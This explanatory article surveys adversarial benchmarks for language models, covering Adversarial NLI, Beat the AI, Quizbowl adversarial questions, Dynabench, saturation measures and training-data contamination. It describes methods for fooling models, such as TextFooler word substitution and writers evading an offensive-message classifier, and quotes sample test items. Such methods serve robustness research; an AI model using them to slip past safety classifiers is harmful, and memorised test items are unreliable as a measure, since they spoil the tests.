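# Rebuilding adversarial benchmarks with each new generation of language models

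## What an adversarial benchmark is and why it stops being hard

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to compare language models. Each question, together with its stated answer, is a test item. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly. In an adversarial benchmark, researchers write, alter or select the items so that some existing model gets them wrong but people still get them right.

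An adversarial benchmark involves at least two models. The builders use the source model to select items, keeping only those it gets wrong. Researchers then report the score of the tested model, which may be several years newer. The source model scores near zero because of how the items were selected, so only other models' scores are informative.

The property under test is robustness. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, reduce the competing definitions to one. Suppose a model $f$ learned its task from inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, drawn from a distribution $D$. Now test it on pairs $(x', y')$ from a different distribution $D'$. Its robustness is its expected accuracy there:

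$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D'}\,[f(x')=y']$$

$D'$ may differ from $D$ naturally, as when a model encounters an unfamiliar dialect, or because somebody constructed it to cause errors. Adversarial benchmarks are the second kind, and are meant to show when a model has high ordinary accuracy but low robustness.

### The tasks and the early models

Much of the early work used two tasks. One was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a text and a statement called the hypothesis, then decides whether the text entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

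In question answering, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. In the best-known version, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), the passage comes from Wikipedia and the answer is a run of words from the passage.

The usual source models were BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), language models that learned from large amounts of text by filling in missing words. Researchers then fine-tuned them, which means they trained them further on labelled examples of one task. A BERT fine-tuned for NLI could only choose among three labels. One common version of BERT had 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

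### What counts as an adversarial item

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, state the standard definition for a classifier $F$. Given an original text $x$, the classifier picks the most probable label from the set $Y$ of possible labels, and that label is the correct one, $y$:

$$F(x)=\arg\max_{\dot y\in Y}P(\dot y\mid x)=y$$

An attacker makes a change $\delta$ that people overlook, giving $x'=x+\delta$. The attack succeeds if $F(x')\neq y$.

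The plus sign comes from work on images, where $\delta$ is a pattern of noise too faint to see. In text, however, readers can see nearly every changed letter, and one changed word can reverse the meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a second condition, $\mathrm{Sim}(x',x)\geq\epsilon$, where Sim is a computed similarity between the two texts and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity allowed. It also sets three requirements that only people can judge: readers must still give the original answer, the altered text must mean the same as the original, and it must read as natural language.

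The human part of the definition is harder to check. Anyone can test whether $F(x')\neq y$ by running the model, but whether $y$ is still the right answer to $x'$ depends on how people read it. Without checking this, an attacker could change "good" to "bad" in a film review and count the changed prediction as a success.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give an example in which the passage gains one sentence. It concerns old quarterbacks, and it mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game, and BiDAF, a question-answering model of the time, correctly answered John Elway. Then came an extra sentence at the end: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model switched its answer to Jeff Dean. The new sentence shares words with the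 question and has no bearing on it. (This attack changes what the passage says, so it breaks the same-meaning requirement of Jin and colleagues. It keeps the correct answer fixed, which is the part that matters for scoring.)

Across sixteen published models, such sentences cut the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 75% to 36%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. That drop overstates how much a single added sentence confuses people, because the attack tried up to five candidate sentences per question and kept the most damaging, so a mistake on any one of them could lower the score. When Jia and Liang added just one approved sentence, chosen at random, people scored 89.2.

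People can also write an item from scratch. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a benchmark built this way with crowdworkers. One writer received a short biography of Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, which ends by mentioning his assassination. The writer had to produce a hypothesis that follows from the text but that the model, a fine-tuned BERT, would misjudge, and wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The text entails this statement because an assassination requires an assassin, and two other people agreed that it does. The model answered "neutral". The writer guessed that it had not recognised the phrase "laid waste".

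This item has no original $x$ from which to measure a distance, so the formal definition does not quite cover it. It still meets the core condition that people agree on a label and the source model gives a different one.

### How a fixed test wears out

A static benchmark, whose items stay fixed after publication, stops being useful when the leading models all score near the top. Researchers call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the best models score about the same but well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

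Their index measures the bunching. Take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ on a test of $n$ items, and compare the gap with its estimated uncertainty:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

The formula uses $\sqrt n$ instead of the usual $n$ so that very large test sets don't dominate. $S$ runs from 0 to 1, and the study counts 0.7 and above as high saturation. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is highly saturated. In the September 2026 score table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, six leading models score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The top five scores give $R\approx0.28$ and $S\approx0.93$.

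The historical case is GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE's makers judged solving it to be "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". Models saturated it within a year, and they soon ranked above people on the leaderboard of its harder successor, SuperGLUE, as well. Nie and colleagues compare this with older computer vision benchmarks. Models took around 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a set of photographs.

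The simplest explanation for such a collapse is that models got better at the task, and in 2026 there is strong evidence for it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers who each spent weeks on one. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that owns the test, wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

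Epoch declared the tier saturated. It was not quite saturated in the stricter sense of Akhtar and colleagues, since the five models in OpenAI's table still ranged from 73.2% to 97.6%, which gives $S\approx0.18$. But a better model than Astra could score only slightly higher on Tier 4, so the test cannot show how much better it is. Epoch has since moved to harder material. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026 and asked five AI systems for computer-checked proofs or disproofs. Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero.

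Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the task. Data sets contain accidental patterns, or artefacts, which predict the right answer without causing it. Suppose crowdworkers often use the word "not" when asked to write a contradiction. A model can then learn that "not" signals a contradiction and ignore the text. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which NLI models did well after seeing only the hypothesis, without the text it should be compared to. Such a model looks competent on an ordinary test set because the test items come from the same crowdworkers, with the same habits.

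A benchmark also stops being hard when its test items, or the material behind them, end up in a newer model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a recent case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks from public code repositories, with the original human repair as the reference solution. OpenAI had an older model, GPT-5, question three newer ones over up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the reference repair or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to reproduce the new code and the line numbers it changed. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

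Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, a modest trend that is not statistically significant on its own. In a model that included many factors, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The size result should be discounted somewhat, because the index includes $n$, so a larger test lowers $S$ by construction. They also found no benefit from keeping test items private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to settle much.

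They also do not treat saturation as a failure in itself, because a full score on a valid test means that models have mastered what it tested.

### The proposed remedy

Many researchers respond to a saturated test by publishing a harder one and waiting for that to saturate too. The adversarial proposal is to make the renewal routine and to let each generation of models set the difficulty of the next test. One pass is a round, and it has four steps:

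1. Build items against the strongest model available, keeping those it gets wrong.
2. Have people other than the writer verify that each stated answer is right, and throw out the items they dispute.
3. Test other models, including newer ones, on what survives.
4. Train or choose a stronger source model and start again.

A benchmark that researchers renew in this way is called a dynamic benchmark. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds for Adversarial NLI, and Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a public web platform for continuing the process on several tasks. Cao and colleagues use software to draft items by attacking the previous model. People then screen the drafts, and the items that pass become the test for the new model.

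Rebuilding a benchmark with each new model addresses some causes of saturation better than others. It handles leakage well, at least until the new items are published, because a model trained last year cannot have seen items written last week. It also removes items that the source model could solve through a shortcut, because the builders keep only items that model fails, though new writers' habits may introduce other shortcuts. If models have really improved, rebuilding provides harder items only as long as people can still find ones the models fail.

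Selecting questions that a model fails also selects questions with faulty answer keys, because the key can be wrong when the two disagree. Such errors can be common even in static tests. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, often automatic checks that rejected correct repairs. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in June 2026. A low score therefore establishes that a test is hard for a model, but whether the test measures robustness fairly depends on the verification step and on whether the items probe weaknesses that matter beyond the model used to find them.

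### What the older model does in the loop

An existing model can play three different roles in building the next test. One is to serve as a target, as in Adversarial NLI, where people write the examples and the older model only answers them, so the writers learn immediately whether they have fooled it. Humanity's Last Exam uses models in much the same way, with subject experts writing questions that leading models failed.

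An automatic attack can instead develop items against the older model, called the source model. TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) deletes each word of a text in turn and records how far the model's confidence drops. It then tries synonyms for the most influential words, choosing ones that fit the grammar and preserve the meaning, until the prediction changes. The attack uses only the model's outputs, but it requires about 166 queries for a one-sentence film review. On such reviews, it cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about a sixth of the words. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used this attack and others, with BERT and RoBERTa as the source models, to build AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of GLUE.

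Finally, a language model can be the attacker and write the wording itself. BERT-ATTACK, another method in AdvGLUE, is an early and limited example. It finds the words that matter most to the prediction and uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. One copy of BERT can suggest the words while a fine-tuned copy serves as the source model they must fool. A modern attacker model can write the whole item, which saves human labour but doesn't settle who checks the answer.

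## How people write test items against successive models

People writing test items see the source model's answer immediately and revise each item until the model gets it wrong or they give up. Several groups used this process between 2018 and 2021. They differed in who wrote the items, how much of the model's workings the writers saw, who checked the answers, and whether anyone trained a new model on the results.

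### Trivia questions for people and machines

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited writers from Quizbowl, a trivia competition for school and university teams. Two teams listen to a question made up of a paragraph of clues, and the first team that knows the answer interrupts, or "buzzes". The clues run from obscure to easy, so a player who knows more can buzz earlier.

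That ordering suits human memory but not a computer's. For example, a question whose answer is *Madama Butterfly* opens with a supposedly hard clue about the aria "Un Bel Di", but a simple program can answer it immediately by matching words against stored text. The word "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a program can answer any question containing it with a single if-then rule. Wallace and colleagues wanted questions that people could still answer but such programs could not.

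In the first round, writers attacked a retrieval system, which searches for stored text that shares words with the question. In the second, they attacked either a retrieval system or a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in sequence and picks an answer from a fixed list. The second-round models also had more training data, about 110,000 questions, and the number of possible answers rose from 11,000 to 25,000.

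The writing screen showed the system's top five guesses and the point in the question where it first got the answer right. It also highlighted the words that mattered most to the current guess. For the neural network, the highlighting came from a derivative. If $f$ is the model's prediction and $v_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $w_i$, then the word's importance is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\cdot v_i$$

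This estimates how much the prediction would change if someone deleted the word.

One writer chose Johannes Brahms as the answer and began with a clue about Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the pieces behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answered Brahms immediately. Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the writer replaced it with a description of his job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system switched to Chopin. A later sentence gave the title of the variations in English, and the system answered Brahms again. The writer changed the title to German, and the system got it wrong again. Each edit kept the fact but removed a phrase that the system could match.

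The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval systems and 406 against the neural network. Writers could still submit a question if they could not beat the system, so the set includes some that the source model answered correctly.

To check that the questions were fair to people, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions. The adversarial questions were no harder for the players, who answered 89.7% of them correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Players also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 41.6% of the text still unread against 28.3%, a statistically significant difference.

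The machines did much worse on the first-round questions. Even a third system that the writers had not targeted, a simple neural model that averages word representations, fell from 54.1% accuracy on ordinary questions to 32.4% on these. In the second round, questions written against the retrieval system again lowered the accuracy of every system, while those written against the neural network affected only the neural models. Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to the writers' methods. Writers beat the retrieval system largely by removing names, which the neural models also relied on. They could beat the neural network by adding an unfamiliar clue, which has little effect on a retrieval system. For example, in a question about Tiananmen Square, a clue about "the history of shaving" (a joke about portraits of Communist leaders, from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao) stopped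 the network from using a later clue that it had previously recognised.

Wallace and colleagues also held live matches. The best Quizbowl system of the time, from the company Studio Ousia, had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions in 2017. On 40 questions written against the retrieval system, a human team of similar strength beat it 300–30. At a second event, seven human teams played various systems on more than 400 questions written against the neural network. The humans won every match, though a few were close.

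In a sample of 100 questions, 38% relied on paraphrase and 25% required several steps of reasoning. The correct answer to one question was 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae, but the system answered "Battle of Thermopylae". Paraphrase and multi-step reasoning are reasonable tests of robustness. Another 26% of the questions contained clues that neither Wikipedia nor past questions covered, such as a literary critic's remark about the price of eggs in a play. A system can fail those because it lacks the fact, which is a gap in knowledge more than a lack of robustness.

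### The procedure of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues gave the writing to crowdworkers and made retraining part of the loop. An item from their second round shows the steps.

The writer received a Wikipedia passage about melee weapons as the context and "contradiction" as the target label, which appeared on screen as "definitely incorrect". The passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The source model immediately classified it as "entailment", and the writer saw the model's probability for each of the three labels. If the model had been correct, the writer would have tried another hypothesis for the same passage, with up to five tries in round 1 and ten in later rounds. Because the model was wrong, the writer only had to explain why the target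 label was right or why the model might have missed it.

Two other workers then labelled the pair without a model involved. If both verifiers agree with the writer, the builders keep the item and its label. On the melee item they split, one choosing "contradiction" and the other "neutral", so a third worker broke the tie in the writer's favour. If the verifiers agree with each other but not with the writer, their label replaces the writer's, and the item goes only into the training set. If the verifiers cannot agree at all, the builders discard the item.

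Hypotheses that the model classified correctly also went into the training set, without verification. The test set contains only model errors that verifiers confirmed, with equal numbers for each label. Some of its items come from "exclusive" writers whose work never appears in the training data, which helps show how much a model's score depends on having learned the other writers' habits.

The source model changed with each round:

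- In round 1 it was BERT-Large, fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, two large crowdsourced NLI datasets.
- In round 2 it was a group of RoBERTa models, fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset called FEVER and the new data from round 1. The models differed only in their random starting points, and the software picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.
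- In round 3 it was another group of RoBERTa models, with the round 2 data added to their training.

The passages in the first two rounds came only from Wikipedia, while round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. A difference between rounds 2 and 3 could therefore come from the stronger model people wrote against or from the new kinds of text.

The verified error rate is the share of all submitted items that the model got wrong and verifiers confirmed. It was 18.3% in round 1, 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3. On the Wikipedia passages in round 3 it was 6.9%, so the slight overall rise from round 2 seems to come from the new genres. Before verification, the rates were 29.7%, 16.6% and 17.5%, so verifiers confirmed about 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 and only about half in the later rounds.

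### What retraining changed

The final dataset has about 163,000 training items and 3,200 test items. The table gives accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, source model of round 1 | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| BERT after training on round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa, source model of round 2 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
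| RoBERTa, source model of round 3 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa after training on all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Each source model scores below chance (33%) on its own round. BERT scores zero because of how the builders selected the items. RoBERTa can score above zero because one copy might correctly answer an item that fooled another. Its scores are still well below chance, so the copies shared many of the weaknesses that writers found.

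Training on a round's items raises a model's score on that round's test. RoBERTa's score rose from 19.3% to 44.3% on round 2, and from 20.4% to 44.4% on round 3. The model at first appears to have overcome the weaknesses that the writers exposed.

A control experiment in the same paper makes the gain look less impressive. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on the same data but showed it only the hypotheses, without the passages. It scored 42.8% on round 3, almost as high as the full model's 44.4%. This version can only have used artefacts in the wording, and the full model may have relied largely on them too. The round 1 results are more encouraging, because the full model scored 73.8% and the hypothesis-only version 49.7%.

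Nie and colleagues conclude that the later test sets were too hard for models of the time. To rule out bad training data as the cause, they trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone and tested it on MNLI, where it scored about 86%. BERT scored about the same after training on nearly six times as much ordinary data, including MNLI's own training set. The adversarial items therefore teach models something about inference, even if this barely shows in their round 3 test scores.

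Two further comparisons support that. When Nie and colleagues replaced half of an ordinary training set with the same amount of adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy on round 1 development items (a held-out set separate from the test) rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while its scores on SNLI and MNLI hardly changed. On stress tests that other researchers had built, adding Adversarial NLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. Nie and colleagues also list negation and word overlap among the areas where the training helped, but RoBERTa's scores on those changed by less than a point. The large gain on numerical reasoning makes sense because writers had targeted that weakness heavily, with 38% of the round 1 development items involving numbers or dates.

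RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the items by writers reserved for that set, while BERT scored 49.3% and 44.2%. Nie and colleagues call these differences negligible, but four or five points is a lot when the scores on the whole set are at most about 20 points above chance.

### Items that pass verification and are still doubtful

A linguist reviewed 500 development items per round and marked 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable, a low rate for items written to be tricky. But some published examples have problems that agreement between verifiers does not reveal.

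One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and its label in the answer key is "entailment". The writer explained that it was 2019, and two verifiers agreed with the label. It was correct that year, but in 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that calculates their ages from the current date loses a point for a correct answer.

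In another passage, a man called Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing in a survey. The hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The correct answer in the key is "contradiction", and again two verifiers agreed, because in conversation "some" usually suggests "not all". In logic, however, "all" implies "some", so the source model's answer, "entailment", is defensible. The item is hard for the model, but it tests whether the model shares a convention about language use, so a model could fail it with no flaw in its reasoning.

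### Three source models of rising strength

Adversarial NLI changed its source model, training data and passages as it went along, so it cannot isolate the effect of a stronger source model. To isolate that effect, *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) had people write questions separately against three question-answering models of increasing strength: BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. All three were trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where their F1 scores were 77.5%, 90.3% and 93.6%, respectively.

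The writer read a passage, composed a question and highlighted the answer in the text. The model then answered the same question. If the two answers had an F1 overlap above 40%, the model won and the writer tried again. This lenient threshold kept a writer from winning just because the model answered "New York City" where the writer had marked "New York". Writers won 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. They produced 12,000 questions against each model, of which 10,000 were for training.

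Three more people attempted each validation and test question, and the question was kept if at least one of them gave a matching answer. The share kept fell from 88.0% for questions written against BiDAF to 82.6% for those written against RoBERTa. Even among the questions kept, people found those written against stronger models harder, as the bottom row of the next table shows. Each row above it gives RoBERTa's F1 after a different kind of training.

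| RoBERTa trained on | SQuAD | Questions against BiDAF | Questions against BERT | Questions against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 questions against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 questions against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 questions against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of these, with the full SQuAD set | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
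| One person, chosen at random | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

In every training row, the questions get harder as the model they were written against gets stronger. In the last column, RoBERTa scores almost as well after training on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF (39.9) as after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself (41.0). Old adversarial data therefore keeps much of its value for training.

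Questions written against a weaker model keep less of their value as a test. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored within about four points of humans on the questions written against BiDAF, but 21 points below humans on those written against RoBERTa. That 21-point gap is only partly due to selecting questions that RoBERTa got wrong, because BERT, after the same training, scored 54.2 on the same questions, also far below humans.

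When RoBERTa was trained only on adversarial questions, its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 82.8 to 72.1 as the models those questions were written against got stronger. Adding the full SQuAD set to the training data removed the loss. BiDAF, the oldest model, did not benefit from training on the questions written against it. It scored 11.6 on them after that training and 15.7 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions, so retraining works only if the model can learn from the adversarial questions.

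Bartolo and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model. They retrained each source model on the same data with a different random starting point and order of examples. By construction, the original models had answered none of the adversarial test questions exactly. The new copies answered 11.6% (BiDAF), 18.9% (BERT) and 16.1% (RoBERTa) of them exactly. A model's score on its own test can therefore rise by that much without the model becoming any better, and an evaluation of a new model should allow for this.

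### Offensive messages, with a comparison group

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had people write test messages against successive versions of a classifier that detects offensive messages. Real users try to get around such classifiers, so the adversarial setting resembles actual use.

Dinan and colleagues started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant anything not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". After each round of 1,000 messages, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. From the second round on, both the original classifier and the latest one had to mark a message as safe. The writer's judgement determined the label of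 each offensive message, while two other workers reviewed each of the safe messages added to complete the dataset.

The study also had a comparison group, which is rare in this literature, of other workers who wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to beat a classifier. Of those messages, 18.2% contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Adversarial writers instead used negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that a reader needs background knowledge to recognize as insulting.

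Dinan and colleagues then compared two classifiers, one trained on the ordinary messages and one on the same number of adversarial messages. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages the classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the three adversarial rounds, the classifier trained on ordinary messages scored 68.6, 31.8 and 13.7, and the one trained on adversarial messages scored 78.2, 62.1 and 59.9. Since both had the same amount of training data, the advantage came from the kind of data.

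The adversarial classifier also raised more false alarms. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, it caught 86% of the offensive ones, compared with 82% for the original classifier. But only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, compared with 85% for the original, so someone who runs a discussion forum might well prefer the original.

Workers found the classifiers harder to beat with each round until the fourth, when they had to reply within a conversation and beating the classifier became easier again. In one example, a person mentions a love of reading, and the partner replies "reading the menu doesnt count", which isn't offensive by itself. Three rounds of training had made the classifier robust to insults in single sentences, but that robustness carried over poorly to a slightly different setting. Dinan and colleagues improved the classifier by retraining it with the conversation as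 part of the input, which gave an F1 of 66.4, against 59.0 for a version given only the last message.

### Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues, including Nie and Bartolo, brought such projects together on one platform, Dynabench, which began with four tasks. A visitor could pick a task, write an item in a web browser, and see the model's answer and which words had influenced it. Other people then verified the item.

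The first three rounds for NLI came from Adversarial NLI. A fourth began with two source models of different designs, so that the items would depend less on the weaknesses of one design. For question answering, *Beat the AI* supplied the first round, and a RoBERTa model trained on its questions became the next source model. For sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited sentences from real reviews. The edited sentences were more varied.

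Hate speech detection went through the most rounds, with four completed. The first source model was a RoBERTa trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. Trained analysts wrote the items instead of crowdworkers, because deciding what counts as hate is difficult. From the second round on, the analysts also wrote a second version of about half the entries, changing only a few words to turn a hateful statement into an acceptable one or the reverse. These pairs make it harder for a model to succeed by reacting to single words.

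Over the four rounds the model's error rate fell, and the later models were the most accurate on every round's data. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's makers had tried. Two of the Dynabench researchers had helped to make HateCheck, so it is not fully independent, but its items came from outside the loop. This makes the result better evidence of robustness than the scores on the loop's own data, which the same small team of analysts wrote. Four rounds is still a short run, and a later experiment went to twenty.

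Kiela and colleagues reported verified error rates of 33.2% for NLI, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for sentiment and 43.9% for hate speech, and took them as proof that language processing was "far from solved". They warned against comparing rates across tasks because the source models and writing interfaces differed. The NLI rate is also much higher than the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues had reported for the first three rounds, which make up all but about a thousand of the platform's 170,294 NLI items. A thousand new items could not raise the rate that much, so the two teams must have counted differently.

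Facebook's AI laboratory released Dynabench in 2020, according to *Dynaboard* (2021), the laboratory's announcement of an added service for evaluating models on more than accuracy. The laboratory later handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its benchmarks of AI hardware. By then Dynabench had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 contributed examples. Kiela and colleagues' original code repository now directs contributors to the consortium's version.

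MLCommons broadened Dynabench's purpose. Its first plans for the platform included DataPerf, a competition that compares datasets and methods for improving them and doesn't require anyone to write adversarial examples. The page of MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* lists three new tasks a year and a "sustainable funding model" among its goals. The page still presents the platform's founding idea, that collecting data dynamically might bring faster progress, as an open question.

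### Adversarial NLI in 2026

Nie and colleagues promised that if their benchmark wore out, "we will always be able to collect a new round". In practice, researchers have kept using the first three rounds, so a benchmark meant to be dynamic has in effect become static, and fairly durable. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on the same three test sets in November 2026.

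*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on Adversarial NLI without special training for the task. Smaller versions of the model scored about 33%, which is chance, and the full version, with 175 billion parameters, showed only "signs of life" on round 3. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still found the benchmark challenging for the largest models it tested, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

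Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the following accuracies, averaged over the three rounds. The last two columns come from an experiment in which they deleted every noun from the items.

| Model | MNLI | Adversarial NLI | Kept without nouns, MNLI | Kept without nouns, Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49% | 25% |
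| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63% | 29% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43% | 38% |

Grok 4.7 had the best score, 77.9%, far above the 56.1% of the RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues trained for the task, even though Grok had no such training. Its score comes from only the first 400 items per task. Grok was also the only model that reasoned before answering, because the study switched reasoning off in the others wherever it could. The study includes no recent flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These scores show that Adversarial NLI still separates many current models, but not how close the strongest ones are to saturating it.

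The highest achievable score is also unclear. When Nie and colleagues built the dataset, individual verifiers agreed with the writer's label about 85% of the time, so a score of 77.9% may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

The experiment with deleted nouns bears on whether the test is fair as well as hard. Without nouns, a human reader often cannot tell whether one text follows from another, so a model that still answers correctly is probably using some other cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

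$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on altered ones, and $c$ the score from guessing, which is one third for NLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 87.8% to about 73% when the items were altered, which gives $R=72$. The models that answered directly all kept 36–72% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 54.3% on MNLI and 42–43% on the three adversarial rounds. Writing items against a model removed many, but not all, of the shortcuts in ordinary NLI data.

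Memorisation does not seem to account for the scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo models for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found text from about 72% of the round 1 passages, as expected for Wikipedia, but from only 1–4% of the long hypotheses written about them. Whether a passage appeared in the training data also made no consistent difference to how well a model handled altered items.

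The same study included 316 new NLI items that two language models wrote and volunteers checked, with no attempt to make them adversarial. All eight models scored between 93% and 100% on them. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, got 97–100% on the new items and 75.2% on Adversarial NLI. Part of that gap is due to cleaner answer keys, because the study kept only new items on which every volunteer agreed with the intended label. The rest seems to come from difficulties that crowdworkers found when writing against BERT and RoBERTa in 2019 and that some much larger models still have.

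## How an earlier model is used to build a test for a later one

Software can do much of what the crowdworkers did for Adversarial NLI. It generates thousands of candidate items and discards the ones an existing model gets right. This makes rebuilding the benchmark cheaper, because people only have to check the remaining items. They still have to do this because the software can't check whether an item makes sense.

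### Wrong answers chosen by a filter

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption and the first words of the next caption, and the model picks one of four endings. In one question, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one wrong ending, she is in the crowd, watching the dancers.

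The right endings were real captions, but wrong endings were harder to get because human writers leave artefacts in them. Zellers and colleagues therefore had a small language model write 1,023 different endings for each caption. These were ideal because they usually stayed on topic but often made no physical sense.

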